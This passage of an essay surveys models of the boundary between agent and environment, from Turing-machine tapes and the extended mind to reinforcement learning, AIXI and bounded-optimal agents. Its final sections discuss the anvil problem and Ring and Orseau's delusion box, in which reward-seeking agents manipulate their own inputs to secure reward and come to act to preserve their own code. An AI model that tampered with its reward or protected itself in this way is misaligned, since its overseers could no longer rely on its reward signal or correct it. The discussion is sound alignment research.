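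Wells also uses the external tape to answer psychologists who thought the Turing machine too unlike an animal to be useful. Robert Shaw and Michael McIntyre objected in 1974 that the machine has an infinite memory, which no organism has. Wells replies that the organism in Turing's model is the control, which is finite. The tape stands for the environment and only needs to be extendable. Somebody who works out more digits of π needs more paper, but not a larger brain.

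Wells developed these ideas into what he calls ecological functionalism in *Rethinking cognitive computation* (Wells, 2006). This view treats the mind as a finite automaton that interacts directly with its environment, and it gives the structures of the brain and the environment equal weight in explaining thought. Susan Blackmore welcomed the approach in her review of the book, *Conjure a sheep out of thin air* (Times Higher Education, 2006), but complained that Wells had ignored a wave of similar theories, including Andy Clark's.

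### Objections to an external tape

Wells's thesis lists objections to the idea, including some from people who liked it. The most serious is that a Turing machine's control responds to whatever symbol is under its head, which seems to leave no room for planning.

Wells offers two replies without choosing between them. The first is that a system with enough internal states can respond to its input in very complicated ways and over long periods. He estimates that a brain with ten billion two-state neurons has about 1.27 × 10³⁰ states, but that is the figure for a hundred neurons. The correct number has about three billion digits, which helps his case. The second reply is that people gradually build internal descriptions of the sequences they have lived through, detached from the objects and events that originally drove them, and think with these descriptions. Wells concedes that this may weaken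 the most radical version of the hypothesis, and it does, because such descriptions do much of what the internal tape was supposed to do.

Another objection is that symbols on a tape stay as they are until the head returns, whereas things in the world move, decay and get eaten. Wells replies only that the internal tape has the same problem. This is a fair point against his rivals, since memories change too, but it does not help the external tape. He could have said more about the word "selected" in his hypothesis, because some things in the world, such as ink on paper, road signs and the pages of a cookbook, do stay as they are. But with that defence, much of the world would no longer count as tape.

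The alphabet of a Turing machine is finite, but there is no limit to the things a person can recognize as a 3. The philosopher Robert Kirk gave the examples of a pattern of stones in a desert and a vapour trail in the sky. Wells suggests that people perceive a limited set of basic features and build everything else out of them, much as a universal machine with few symbols can imitate a machine with many by using strings of symbols as codes. Symbols are also discrete, while many quantities in the world are continuous. Wells appeals to categorical perception, in which people hear or see a smoothly varying signal as belonging to one of a few distinct kinds. In both replies, the alphabet depends on both the perceiver and the world, so it belongs to the interface.

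The computer scientist Yorick Wilks objected that a tape can be blank but the world cannot. Wells replies that no rule requires a tape to be blank, and that universal machines cannot work properly on a blank one. The definition of a Turing machine requires only that the tape start with a finite number of marked squares, which would mean that the world is finitely complex if the tape is the world. Wells isn't sure whether that is a problem. Wilks also objected that a tape can run backwards but the world cannot. But a position on the tape doesn't correspond to a moment in time, as a frame's position on a reel of film does. A machine can undo its last ten steps only by taking more steps, and time moves forward during those steps too.

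Wilks's remaining objection was that the hypothesis makes perception trivial. A machine's table lists the symbols it can respond to, so the brain would apparently have to contain copies of the things it perceives. Wells answers that the table describes the machine and need not be part of it. This seems right, since a vending machine can respond to a coin without containing a picture of one.

### The navigator's chart

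The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins reached a similar position by observing a navigation team at work on a US Navy ship, which he describes in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, a later summary of the book's last chapter, he accuses cognitive science of making a "category error" by mistaking the properties of a person interacting with a social and material world for the properties of whatever is inside the person. In the case of Turing's machine, the error would be to take a model of a person with paper and put all of it, including the paper, inside the person's head.

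Navigators of that period found a ship's position by measuring the directions of at least two landmarks, and usually three. They set each direction on a long-armed protractor, laid the protractor on the chart and drew a line on which the ship had to lie. Two crossing lines gave a position. Three usually formed a small triangle, and a large triangle was a sign of a mistake in the procedure. The crew could therefore check for errors by looking at the triangle on the chart, without comparing the three measurements in their heads.

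Hutchins also noticed that the lines do not all begin as pencil marks. When choosing landmarks, a navigator may only imagine the lines while looking at the chart, trace them with a finger on the chart or about half a metre above it, or lay the edge of the protractor where a line would go. These steps are awkward for a theory that assigns every item to either the control or the tape. The imagined line is in the control and the pencil line is on the tape, but a line traced on the paper with a finger is harder to place. Tracing it leaves no mark, so it is not quite on the tape, yet a colleague can see it and dispute it.

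Hutchins is less interested than Wells in drawing a permanent line around the nervous system. In *Distributed Cognition* (2000), the limits of a cognitive process depend on how its elements work together, not on whether they are in the same place. The chart is part of the process only while the team is using it to fix the ship's position. This is a workable rule for studying a task, but the boundary moves from one task to the next.

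Defenders of symbol systems did not think that examples of people using their surroundings counted against their view. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon argued in 1993 that symbol systems can describe and simulate complex human behaviour, including a driver's part in driving a car. Clancey replied in *Situated Action* that his side had never denied this. A successful simulation of the driver doesn't show that everything in the simulation is also in the driver's head, because a programmer can represent the road inside the computer too.

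### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook where he writes whatever he needs to remember. Otto hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, reads in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Inga hears about it too, recalls the address and goes. Most people would say Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, because the notebook entry guides his actions as the stored memory guides hers.

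Clark and Chalmers don't count every book on Otto's shelves as part of his mind. The notebook qualifies because Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking. He also wrote its entries because he had accepted them as true, although Clark and Chalmers are less certain that this condition is necessary.

For Wells, the finite control models the mind and the tape models the environment, even though thinking takes both. Otto's notebook is a tape in this sense, but Clark and Chalmers place it inside his mind, although it is outside his skin. The memory test supports their view. The integrity test counts against it, since someone could alter the address in the notebook far more easily than they could alter Inga's memory. The separation test also counts against it, because the notebook, like any other object, affects Otto only when he looks at it.

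Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work that Clark and Chalmers confuse being coupled to a mind with being part of one. A pencil is coupled to the mathematician who writes with it, but nobody thinks the pencil does mathematics. Adams and Aizawa also suggest that the marks in a notebook, unlike thoughts, have meaning only because people have agreed on one. They add that a notebook lacks the characteristic patterns of human memory, such as retaining the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

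The point about coupling defeats any argument that relies on coupling alone. Clark and Chalmers rely on the role the entry plays in Otto's behaviour, so their argument needs a different reply. The point about human memory depends on how closely something must resemble human recall to count as memory. Putnam argued in 1975 that an octopus and a mammal can both be hungry although their brains are physically very different, because hunger has a similar role in each. If an octopus can remember things without sharing every quirk of human recall, lacking those quirks does not disqualify the notebook either. The argument about meaning is harder to answer, because ink seems to depend on a reader for its meaning in a way that a memory does not.

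In *Extending the Predictive Mind* (2022), Clark discussed how people come to rely on aids such as notebooks. On his account, the brain predicts the results of possible actions, including what it would learn from them, so it can choose to glance at a notebook when that would be useful. Adams and Aizawa could accept this, since a brain may have good reasons to use a tool that is not part of the mind. Other writers use Markov blankets to look for the mind's boundary in the statistics of its interactions with the world.

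### A program on the tape, an egg on the stove

Even if Wells is right about people, the line between control and tape may not be the line between agent and environment in general. Suppose, for example, that a universal machine imitates the parity machine described earlier. Its tape then holds the parity machine's rules, its current state and the digits it is reading. If everything on a tape is environment, the parity machine's control is part of the environment. But anyone who treats the parity machine as an agent must draw the boundary within the universal machine's tape, with the rules and state as part of the agent and the digits as part of the environment.

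Wells could reply that the hypothesis is about the outermost control, which in the kitchen is the cook. That is reasonable for a cook, who has tastes and skills that do not come from the book. It is less convincing when everything distinctive about an agent is on the tape. A universal machine's control is the same whether it is simulating a parity machine or a chess player, so a boundary around the control would make the two the same agent.

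The cook's kitchen also contains things that, unlike a tape, change without the cook acting on them. While the cook spends five minutes reading the recipe, the recipe stays the same but the egg on the stove gets harder. The mathematician John von Neumann noted that a tape, unlike the automaton working on it, has no states that it can move between on its own. A tape still meets the earlier definition of an environment, but it is unusual in changing only when something acts on it.

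Most environments, unlike a Turing machine's tape, change even when the agent does nothing to them. Wells also gives the example of a swift catching insects above a building. The insects keep flying while the bird looks elsewhere, so it cannot leave one in place and return to it, as a machine can with a symbol. The external tape hypothesis is strongest for the parts of the world that stay as people leave them, which are the parts people use as memory.

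### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

Von Neumann wanted to know what kind of organization allows an automaton to build a copy of itself. A Turing machine can't literally do this, because it only changes marks on a tape, and the tape is quite unlike the machine. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, explains how von Neumann removed that difference.

Von Neumann first imagined an automaton floating on a lake among an endless supply of the parts it was made of, such as switches, girders and devices for cutting and joining. Its tape was a zigzag of girders, with an extra girder sticking out at a corner to represent a 1 and none to represent a 0. To write a 1, the automaton picked a girder out of the water and welded it on, so a piece of the environment became part of the tape.

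Movement made this model complicated, so von Neumann replaced the lake with an infinite grid of square cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and the same rule determines every cell's next state from its current state and those of the four cells that share an edge with it. One state is blank. Twenty belong to working cells, which are either arrows that pass pulses in one direction or junctions that combine and split them. The other eight are brief stages that a blank cell passes through as incoming pulses turn it into an arrow or a junction. Pulses can also turn a working cell blank again, so signals can both build and destroy the cells that carry them.

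The automaton is a pattern in this grid, and it has a control, a tape and a constructor. Each internal state is a small circuit in the control that sends out pulses when the automaton is in that state. The tape is a row of cells, in which a blank cell represents 0 and a downward arrow represents 1. To read a cell, the control sends it the pulse sequence 10101. If the cell is an arrow, all five digits pass through and return to the control. If the cell is blank, the first four digits are used up in turning it into an arrow, and only the final 1 returns. The control can tell the two results apart, but the cell ends up as an arrow either way, so the automaton has to restore any 0 before it moves on.

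The constructor has its own control circuits and an arm, which is a path of cells that can grow into blank parts of the grid. The tape lists the position, width and height of the machine to be built, followed by the state of every cell in it. The arm goes to the far corner of the site and works back across it, setting each cell to the state listed on the tape.

Suppose that the tape describes the automaton's own control and constructor. The automaton then reproduces in three stages:

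- It reads the description and builds a second control and constructor.
- It copies the description, symbol by symbol, onto a tape for the new machine.
- It sends a pulse into the new machine to start it.

*From Idea to Reality* identifies the double use of the tape as the fundamental idea. Von Neumann's automaton first follows the tape as instructions and then copies it without interpreting it. The tape describes only the rest of the machine, because a description that included itself would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end.

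In von Neumann's automaton, the control and the tape differ only in how their cells are arranged. No symbol on the tape of Turing's universal machine could alter the control's table, but in von Neumann's grid, pulses of the right kind can erase a cell of the control as easily as a cell of the tape. The integrity test therefore gives no reason to draw the boundary between control and tape.

Reproduction gives a reason to put the tape inside. The new machine could not reproduce without a copy of the description, so the tape is as much a part of what the parent passes on as the control is. But the parent does not copy the blank cells beyond the end of the description, which are unused space until a machine builds or writes there.

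This does not make every tape part of an organism. Burks points out that the same constructor can build many different machines and attach a tape with any contents to each. A tape holding a table of logarithms is more like a textbook for the offspring than like its genes. It may look the same as a tape with genetic instructions and connect to the control in the same way, so whether a tape belongs to the organism depends on what is written on it and how the machine uses it.

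Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands discuss a smaller pattern of cells, called Bittorio, that has no tape. It is a closed ring that changes from one stable configuration to another when it meets certain sequences in its surroundings, and ignores others. What counts as an input to such a system depends on its organization and history. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands conclude that the strict separation of machine, program and data breaks down in these systems. Bittorio still has an inside (the ring) and an outside (everything around it), so a model can have a boundary between agent and environment without dividing control from tape.

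## Models with a fixed interface: interactive machines, reinforcement learning and AIXI

A Turing machine's tape changes only when the head writes on it, so the machine can take as long as it likes over each step. A lift or a web server cannot, because requests reach it while it is busy with something else. It also has to keep running instead of halting with an answer. Models of such systems have an environment that acts on its own. Their designers fix the interface first, and the agent and the environment are then whatever lies on each side of it.

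### Who controls each action

An input/output automaton has a set of states, possibly infinite, and an action labels each step from one state to another. Lynch and Tuttle (1988), in *An Introduction to Input/Output Automata*, sort these actions by what controls when they happen. The automaton controls the timing of its output actions, which are visible to the environment, and its internal actions, which are not. The environment controls the timing of input actions, and the automaton cannot block them, because the definition requires it to have a step for every input in every state.

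One of their examples is a candy machine with two buttons and a single variable, which starts at 0. Pushing button 1 sets the variable to 1, and the machine can then dispense a Skybar. Pushing button 2 sets it to 2, and the machine can then dispense either a Heath bar or an Almond Joy. Dispensing a bar sets the variable back to 0. A second automaton represents the customer. Button pushes are outputs of the customer and inputs to the machine, and bars are outputs of the machine and inputs to the customer. When the customer pushes a button, both automata take a step at the same time.

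Suppose a customer pushes button 1 and then button 2 before anything comes out. The variable goes from 0 to 1 to 2, and the request for a Skybar is lost. In Communicating Sequential Processes, a rival model, the machine could have blocked the second push. Lynch and Tuttle allow the second push, but they guarantee a bar of the right kind for every push only if pushes and bars alternate.

The separation test holds here by definition, because one automaton can affect another only through an action they share. The integrity test gives a weaker result, because the customer can overwrite the machine's only variable at any moment, though only in ways the machine's own steps allow.

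Lynch and Tuttle also explain how to combine automata into a larger one, provided that no two of them control the same action. When the candy machine and the customer are combined, all five actions become outputs of the combined automaton. It has no inputs, so nothing outside can affect it. The definition still separates the machine from the customer, because it has to record which component controls which actions in order to rule out unfair runs, such as one in which a greedy customer pushes button 1 for ever without giving the machine a turn.

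This model has no division between control and tape. An automaton's memory is its state, whether the real system stores it in circuits or on paper.

### A tape that survives between inputs

*Turing Machines, Transition Systems, and Interaction* (Goldin, Smolka and Wegner, 2001) describes a persistent Turing machine, which has a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape and a work tape that it can read and write freely. The environment places a string on the input tape. The machine computes, writes a string on the output tape and halts, and then the environment supplies the next input. This cycle repeats forever, and the work tape keeps its contents from one input to the next.

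One round of this process takes an input i and a work tape w and produces a new work tape w′ and an output o:

(i, w) → (w′, o).

The control begins every round in the same internal state, so w′ is all that the machine carries forward. A simple example is a latch, which outputs the first digit of the previous input, or 1 if there was no previous input. One way to build it is to store that digit on the work tape:

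| Input | Work tape before | Output | Work tape after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Goldin and colleagues use the latch to prove that keeping the work tape between rounds lets a machine behave in ways it otherwise couldn't. They call a machine *amnesic* if it behaves as though its work tape were blank at the start of every round. In the third round above, the latch answers the input 0 with the output 0. An amnesic machine that can give this answer in its third round can also give it in its first. But the latch's first output is always 1, so no amnesic machine can behave as the latch does.

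The latch does not need interaction, since a machine given the whole sequence of inputs in advance could output a 1 followed by that sequence. In general, though, a later input may depend on an earlier output, so nobody can write out the inputs beforehand. For example, a traveller who learns that one seat is taken may ask for another.

The work tape is clearly on the agent's side of the boundary, and for once all four tests agree. The machine can write anything on it, the tape carries the machine's past, the environment cannot alter it, and everything the environment does reaches the machine through the input tape. Turing's 1936 machine kept its memory in the control, but the control of a persistent Turing machine retains nothing from one input to the next. The environment now has its own tapes, one to write on and one to read, so the work tape no longer has to represent the outside world,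 as the tape did in 1936.

The 2004 journal version of the paper adds the hypothesis that persistent Turing machines capture the intuitive notion of sequential interactive computation, much as ordinary Turing machines capture the notion of an algorithm. Baeten, Luttik and van Tilburg (2013) call the machines' input and output arrangements "ad hoc" and prefer to treat interaction as a facility separate from computation. The arrangement is artificial in one respect, because the environment waits until the machine has finished each round, whereas Lynch and Tuttle's customer can push a button at any time.

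### The limit of absolute control

Reinforcement learning also has an environment that takes turns with the agent, but it adds a reward. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe the exchange as a sequence

S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, …

in which S is a state, A an action and R a reward, which is a single number. The environment is a function p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r if the agent takes action a in state s. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time.

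Sutton and Barto count "anything that cannot be changed arbitrarily by the agent" as part of the environment. This usually puts the boundary inside the body of a robot or animal. A robot's motors, joints and sensors are part of the environment, and so are an animal's muscles, skeleton and eyes. The agent can send a command to a motor, but it cannot make the motor turn if it is jammed.

The rule is about what the agent controls, not what it knows. A Rubik's cube is part of the environment even for someone who knows exactly how it works but still can't solve it.

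The reward is also outside the agent, even when the robot's own hardware computes it. Sutton and Barto put it there because the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to set it at will. A robot that earned a point for every can it collected would have no reason to look for cans if it could add points to its own score. In practice, whether a robot can tamper with its score depends on how its builders wired it, but the model assumes that it cannot.

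If the rule were applied literally to a Turing machine, the tape would be part of the agent and the transition table part of the environment, because the machine can change any square of the tape that it reaches but can never change its own table. That result is strange, so the rule is presumably meant for sorting everything other than the decision-maker.

By the memory test, a Markov decision process also puts memory on the environment's side of the interface. The state, which the agent receives before each action, must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Sutton and Barto allow some of it to be memory of earlier sensations. If a robot needs to remember that it has already searched the kitchen, that fact has to be part of the state, because a policy that looks only at the current state carries nothing from one step to the next. The memory then counts as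 part of the environment even if the record is in the robot's own circuits. A persistent Turing machine instead keeps its memory on its own side of the interface.

### One robot, three boundaries

One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has software for interpreting its sensors, navigating and moving its arm. The learning agent makes only the high-level decisions: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. It bases these decisions on whether the battery is high or low. The boundary could also lie further out, so that the agent chose target settings, as in their chemical reactor example, or motor voltages, as in their robot arm example.

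| What the agent includes | Its actions | Its observations | Parts of the robot that are environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | search, wait, recharge | battery high or low | navigation, arm control, motors, battery |
| Planner and navigation | target speeds and positions | location, nearby cans, battery level | motor control, motors, battery |
| All the control software | voltage for each motor | camera picture, joint angles, battery level | motors, joints, sensors, battery |

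The choice of boundary affects what counts as an improvement to the agent. Suppose that searching on a low battery brings in 2 cans, except that in 40% of cases the battery runs out and somebody has to rescue the robot, for a reward of −3. The expected reward is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. If waiting earns 0.5 on average, a planner that looks no further than the next reward should wait. Now suppose that engineers rewrite the navigation software and the battery runs out in only 10% of cases. Searching is then worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, and the planner should search. The rewrite makes the agent better at its job in the same environment if the boundary includes the navigation software, but if the boundary encloses only the planner, the agent is the same and its environment has become easier.

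Sutton and Barto point out that several agents can operate in one robot at once. If one of them is a planner that chooses to search, that choice is the planner's action and also part of the state that a lower-level agent faces.

Even the outermost boundary in the table may put too much inside the agent. When the battery is weak, a motor may receive less than the voltage the software requests, so the agent cannot set the voltage arbitrarily and its action is, strictly, only the request. This reasoning tends to push the boundary inwards until the agent contains little except the choice itself. Sutton and Barto avoid this by treating the boundary as a practical matter, settled once somebody has selected the states, actions and rewards for the task.

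### When the code does not mark the line

A robot has parts that one can point to, but a simple program may not. For example, a program that learns to walk to the end of a corridor of ten squares might be a single loop. The loop compares two numbers to decide whether to go left or right, adds 1 to a variable called "position" or subtracts 1 from it, checks whether "position" has reached 10, and adjusts one of the two numbers accordingly. The programmer thinks of "position" as the environment and the two numbers as the agent, but all three are variables in the same memory, and any line of the loop could change any of them. Someone reading the code with the names removed would have to work out which variables belonged to the agent, and might find more than one reasonable answer.

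Tomasik's *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) describes an even smaller program, which chooses between "smile" and "cry" by checking a private variable called "mood". If another line of the program set "mood" according to the weather, the variable could equally well be an observation. Tomasik also remarks that a digital agent's individual operations are just if-then statements, variable updates and loops. A simulated corridor is made of the same kinds of operations, so one cannot tell from the kind of operation which side of the boundary it belongs to.

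### Moving a step across the boundary

A program can run without anyone deciding where its agent ends, but theorems about the program refer to states, and what counts as a state depends on the boundary. Jiang's example of shrunken Atari pictures showed that moving a processing step across the boundary can change the optimal value function. Jiang also shows that such a move can change the guarantees theorists can prove.

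Jiang's smallest case amounts to a game with a single move. Suppose the screen shows picture A or picture B with equal probability. The pictures differ only in a small lamp, which disappears when the program shrinks the picture. The move earns 1 point after A and 0 after B. The program can represent only one prediction, 0.5, whatever it sees.

If the shrinking is part of the environment, the agent sees the same small picture every time, and the move earns 1 or 0 at random. The true expected reward is 0.5, so the prediction is exactly right. If the shrinking is part of the agent, the environment supplies two different pictures, and the move's true value is 1 for one and 0 for the other. The prediction is then wrong by 0.5 each time, so its mean squared error is 0.25.

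A standard guarantee for this kind of learning is

v ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε′)).

Here v is the expected reward of the policy the program learns, and v* is the highest possible expected reward. C reflects how well the data cover the available moves, and equals 1 when there is only one move. ε is the error due to limited data, and is 0 if the data are unlimited. ε′ is the mean squared error of the best prediction function the program can represent.

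The guarantee is 0.5 − 2√0 = 0.5 if the shrinking is in the environment and 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 if it is in the agent. No policy can earn less than 0 in this game, so the second guarantee is uninformative. The program has only one move to choose from, so it earns 0.5 on average either way. Jiang uses the case only to show the inconsistency.

Jiang's remedy is to stop requiring the predictions to be right for every state. Instead, the program must be able to represent a function f* that meets two conditions:

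- The average prediction of f* equals the average reward, for every distribution of states and actions that could arise from a policy based on one of the program's functions.
- On the data, the mean squared error of any other function f that the program can represent exceeds that of f* by exactly the mean squared difference between f and f*.

Under these conditions, together with a matching assumption about how well the data cover the possible policies, the guarantee becomes

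v ≥ v(f*) − 2√(Cε),

where v(f*) is the expected reward from choosing moves according to f*. In the example, the constant prediction of 0.5 meets both conditions wherever the boundary is, and the guarantee is 0.5 in both descriptions.

The second condition is needed because being right on average is not enough. Suppose that pictures A and B both earn 0.5 and that the program can represent only two functions. One predicts 1 for A and 0 for B, so its average prediction is correct. The other predicts 0.6 for both, so its average prediction is too high. Their mean squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, so a program that minimizes squared error would pick the second function, even though it is wrong on average.

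Jiang extends the remedy to games of many moves by applying it to fitted Q-iteration, a method that repeatedly improves its predictions of total future reward. In general, the remedy is to state every assumption in terms of the values of functions the program can represent, averaged over data that arise naturally. This makes the proofs harder, and checking the conditions for every function and every distribution takes a lot of work. Jiang does not suggest abandoning the older, easier kind of analysis.

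The boundary can also affect behaviour when one program learns from another that has a different boundary. A game simulator produces its dice rolls with a random number generator, whose state is part of the computer's memory. If the environment's state includes that memory, every future roll is already determined, and the optimal policy under that description depends on those rolls. Some researchers have trained neural networks that receive only the screen image to imitate a search program that copies the simulator's entire memory and tries out moves from the copy.

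Jiang proves that such demonstrations can be completely useless in an extreme case. For example, in a game where careful play improves the odds of a final bet, an expert who will see the outcome before betting wins every time and has no reason to play carefully. An imitator who cannot see the outcome needs to play carefully, but the expert never demonstrates how.

### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. It is a mathematical definition of an agent meant to do well in any environment a computer program could produce, whereas the agents described so far each face a particular task.

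Arbital's *Cartesian agent* describes the usual picture, in which the agent and the environment are two Turing machines that each receive the other's output. In Hutter's version, each machine also has a private work tape. One shared tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries observations and rewards back. The boundary therefore lies between two complete machines, each with its own control.

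AIXI chooses its action at step k by the formula

aₖ = arg max over aₖ of Σ over oₖrₖ of … max over aₘ of Σ over oₘrₘ of (rₖ + … + rₘ) · W,

where

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The terms are as follows:

- aᵢ, oᵢ and rᵢ are the action, observation and reward at step i. Those before step k have already happened, and those from step k onwards are possibilities.
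- m is the last step that the agent takes into account.
- U is a universal machine, and q is a program for it. The condition on q means that the program, given the actions one at a time, prints exactly these observations and rewards in reply. Each such program is a possible environment.
- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. A program of 10 bits has 1,024 times the weight of a program of 20 bits, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.
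- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward still to come.
- "max" and "Σ" alternate because the agent will choose each of its future actions after seeing what has happened by then, whereas it has to average over the environment's replies.
- "arg max" is the action that gives the largest result.

Suppose that only one step remains and that only two programs fit everything the agent has observed (infinitely many would actually fit). One is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The other is 5 bits long and gives 0 for left and 3 for right. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Going left scores 1/8 × 1 = 0.125 and going right scores 1/32 × 3 ≈ 0.094, so AIXI goes left. If the longer program gave 5 for going right, the score for right would be about 0.156 and AIXI would go right. The weights do not add up to 1, but rescaling them would not change which action scores higher.

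*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the value of a policy in an environment as the expected future reward given the history, with later rewards discounted. With a suitable discount, the horizon can be infinite. AIXI does not know which environment is the real one, so it chooses actions that maximize value in a weighted mixture of all possible environments.

AIXI uses the entire history at every step, so it would gain nothing by leaving itself a note. Its environment therefore has no counterpart to the tape that helped Turing's human computer. Like Sutton and Barto, Hutter puts the reward on the environment's side, where the program q computes it.

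The formula also assumes that the agent's computation happens outside the environment. The program q receives the actions as symbols and computes only the replies. The environment does not change while the agent evaluates the formula, however long that takes, and nothing in the environment can interfere with the evaluation. No computer could carry out this evaluation, because it would require knowing which programs eventually print the right symbols, and no general method can determine that. Since every environment that AIXI considers is a computer program, AIXI never considers a world in which something computes AIXI. Placing the agent's computation outside the environment is a reasonable simplification for defining ideal behaviour, but it causes trouble when the agent is part of the world it is trying to predict.

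### Function, program and machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, 1995) separates three things that people often call "the agent". The *agent function* gives an action for every sequence of observations. The *agent program* is a finite set of instructions, and the *machine* is the device that runs them, with a given speed and amount of memory. A program l running on a machine M produces an agent function, written Agent(l, M). AIXI is an agent function that no program can produce on any computer. Abel and colleagues recommend building on Russell and Subramanian's work to give reinforcement learning a standard model of an agent.

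The separation lets Russell and Subramanian ask for something achievable. The best agent function may be out of reach, but for a given machine there is a best program, namely the l that maximizes

V(Agent(l, M), E, U),

where E is the environment, U is a measure of how well things turn out, and V is the expected result. They call such a program *bounded optimal*.

One of their illustrations is an automated mail sorter. Suppose that each letter reaches the sorting gate one second after a camera photographs it. One program takes half a second and reads 90% of the addresses correctly, and another takes two seconds and reads 99% correctly. The faster program is better because the slower one's output always arrives after the letter has passed the gate. On a machine three times as fast, the slower program needs about 0.67 seconds and becomes the better choice. Its code is the same, but it now produces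 a different agent function because its output arrives in time to count as an action.

Russell and Subramanian's vocabulary also resolves the difficulty with the universal machine, whose control is the same whether it acts as a parity machine or a chess player. In their terms, the control is the machine and the description on the tape is the program. Together they produce the agent function, which is the chess player. This gives a reason to put at least the part of the tape that holds the description inside the boundary.

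In the mail sorter's world, unlike AIXI's, things keep happening while the agent computes, but the machine M stays fixed. A letter can arrive too soon for the program to deal with it, yet it cannot dislodge a memory chip or alter an instruction, because the environment affects the machine only by sending it observations.

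## Agents that are computed by their own environment

In models with a fixed interface, the environment cannot damage the agent's internal workings. A real robot's computer, however, is part of the robot's physical environment and can be broken like any other object there. Using a model that leaves this out can lead to disastrous actions.

### An anvil in the AIXI formula

Suppose AIXI controls a robot, and a computer on the floor evaluates AIXI's formula, although no real computer could. The robot is holding an anvil above the computer and could let go. AIXI's score for letting go depends on the rewards that programs consistent with the history would output after that action, with shorter programs counting for more.

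One such program might print a black picture and a reward of 0 at every later step. Another might stop printing, in which case it drops out of the sum and adds nothing to the score. Either way, AIXI can expect the anvil to reduce its reward. The Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem* is therefore too sweeping when it says that AIXI doesn't care whether an anvil is about to fall on its head.

But AIXI need not expect this, because it has never dropped an anvil on its computer. Suppose that only two programs fit the history and that ten steps remain. Under the shorter program, holding on earns 1 point a step and letting go earns nothing from then on. The other program is 3 bits longer, which gives it an eighth of the weight, and differs only in that letting go earns 10 points a step. Holding on scores 10 + 10/8 = 11.25 and letting go scores 0 + 100/8 = 12.5, so AIXI drops the anvil. If the other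 program were 4 bits longer instead of 3, holding on would score 10.625 and letting go would score 6.25, so AIXI would hold on.

Real exceptions to the laws of physics would take more than 3 bits to write down, but perhaps not many more. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) point out that some events, such as every pixel of the agent's camera turning black, are simple to describe from the agent's point of view but complicated to describe physically. A program needs little extra length to attach strange consequences to such an event. An agent like AIXI should then be very unsure what will happen if a towel covers the camera.

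Experience would not necessarily help. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of other actions. While it holds the anvil, it gets no evidence about what would happen if it let go. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) discusses a remedy based on a suggestion by Hutter, in which a person watches the robot and lowers its reward as it begins to lift the anvil. That should work for dangers that the robot approaches gradually, if the person recognizes them in time.

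Defenders of AIXI correctly reply that anything that learns by trial and error faces this difficulty in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Children, for example, learn about cliffs without falling off them.

A lighter blow from the anvil raises a difficulty that does belong to the Cartesian model. Suppose the blow cracks the computer and scrambles some of its memory, but the robot keeps running. The formula assumes that AIXI will choose every later action by the same calculation, from the complete and correct history. No program in the sum can change this assumption, because the programs print only observations and rewards. *The Problem with AIXI* illustrates this with a sensor aimed at the storage cells. AIXI could learn to predict the sensor's readings perfectly and still be certain that damage to its body would never corrupt its memories.

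### The delusion box

The second failure can occur even when the agent's predictions are correct. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine an agent that can modify its own inputs as it pleases, using a device they call the delusion box. Suppose the can-collecting robot has one and ten steps remain. Collecting an average of 0.6 cans per step would earn it 6 points, while setting the box to show a reward of 1 at every step would earn it 10. The formula adds up the rewards rₖ + … + rₘ as the agent receives them, so AIXI chooses the box and correctly predicts that it will receive 10 points.

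Sutton and Barto put the reward outside the agent so that the agent could not set it at will. The delusion box breaks that assumption without moving the boundary between agent and environment. Because the robot can now control its observations, they count as part of the robot by the influence test.

Ring and Orseau also make the agent's code part of the environment, where other things can read and alter it. They compare four kinds of agent, each with access to a "delusion box" that lets it alter its own observations. Under reasonable circumstances, the reward-seeking agent ends up behaving exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code, because the box guarantees the reward as long as the code stays intact. The goal-seeking agent can use the box to make its goal appear achieved, and the prediction-seeking agent can use it to make its observations easy to predict. Only the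 knowledge-seeking agent behaves completely as expected, since it learns nothing from observations it has made up.

Another remedy is to define success by the agent's model of the world instead of its inputs. The robot would count the cans its model places in the bin, so the delusion box would not increase the count. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this approach and concedes that it requires an accurate model. An agent without one can fail in simpler ways, however, such as trying to dry its hair with a pistol it mistakes for a hair dryer. This is a reasonable answer to the delusion box, although someone must still specify which features of a learned model count as cans.

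### From an overwritten memory to a computed agent

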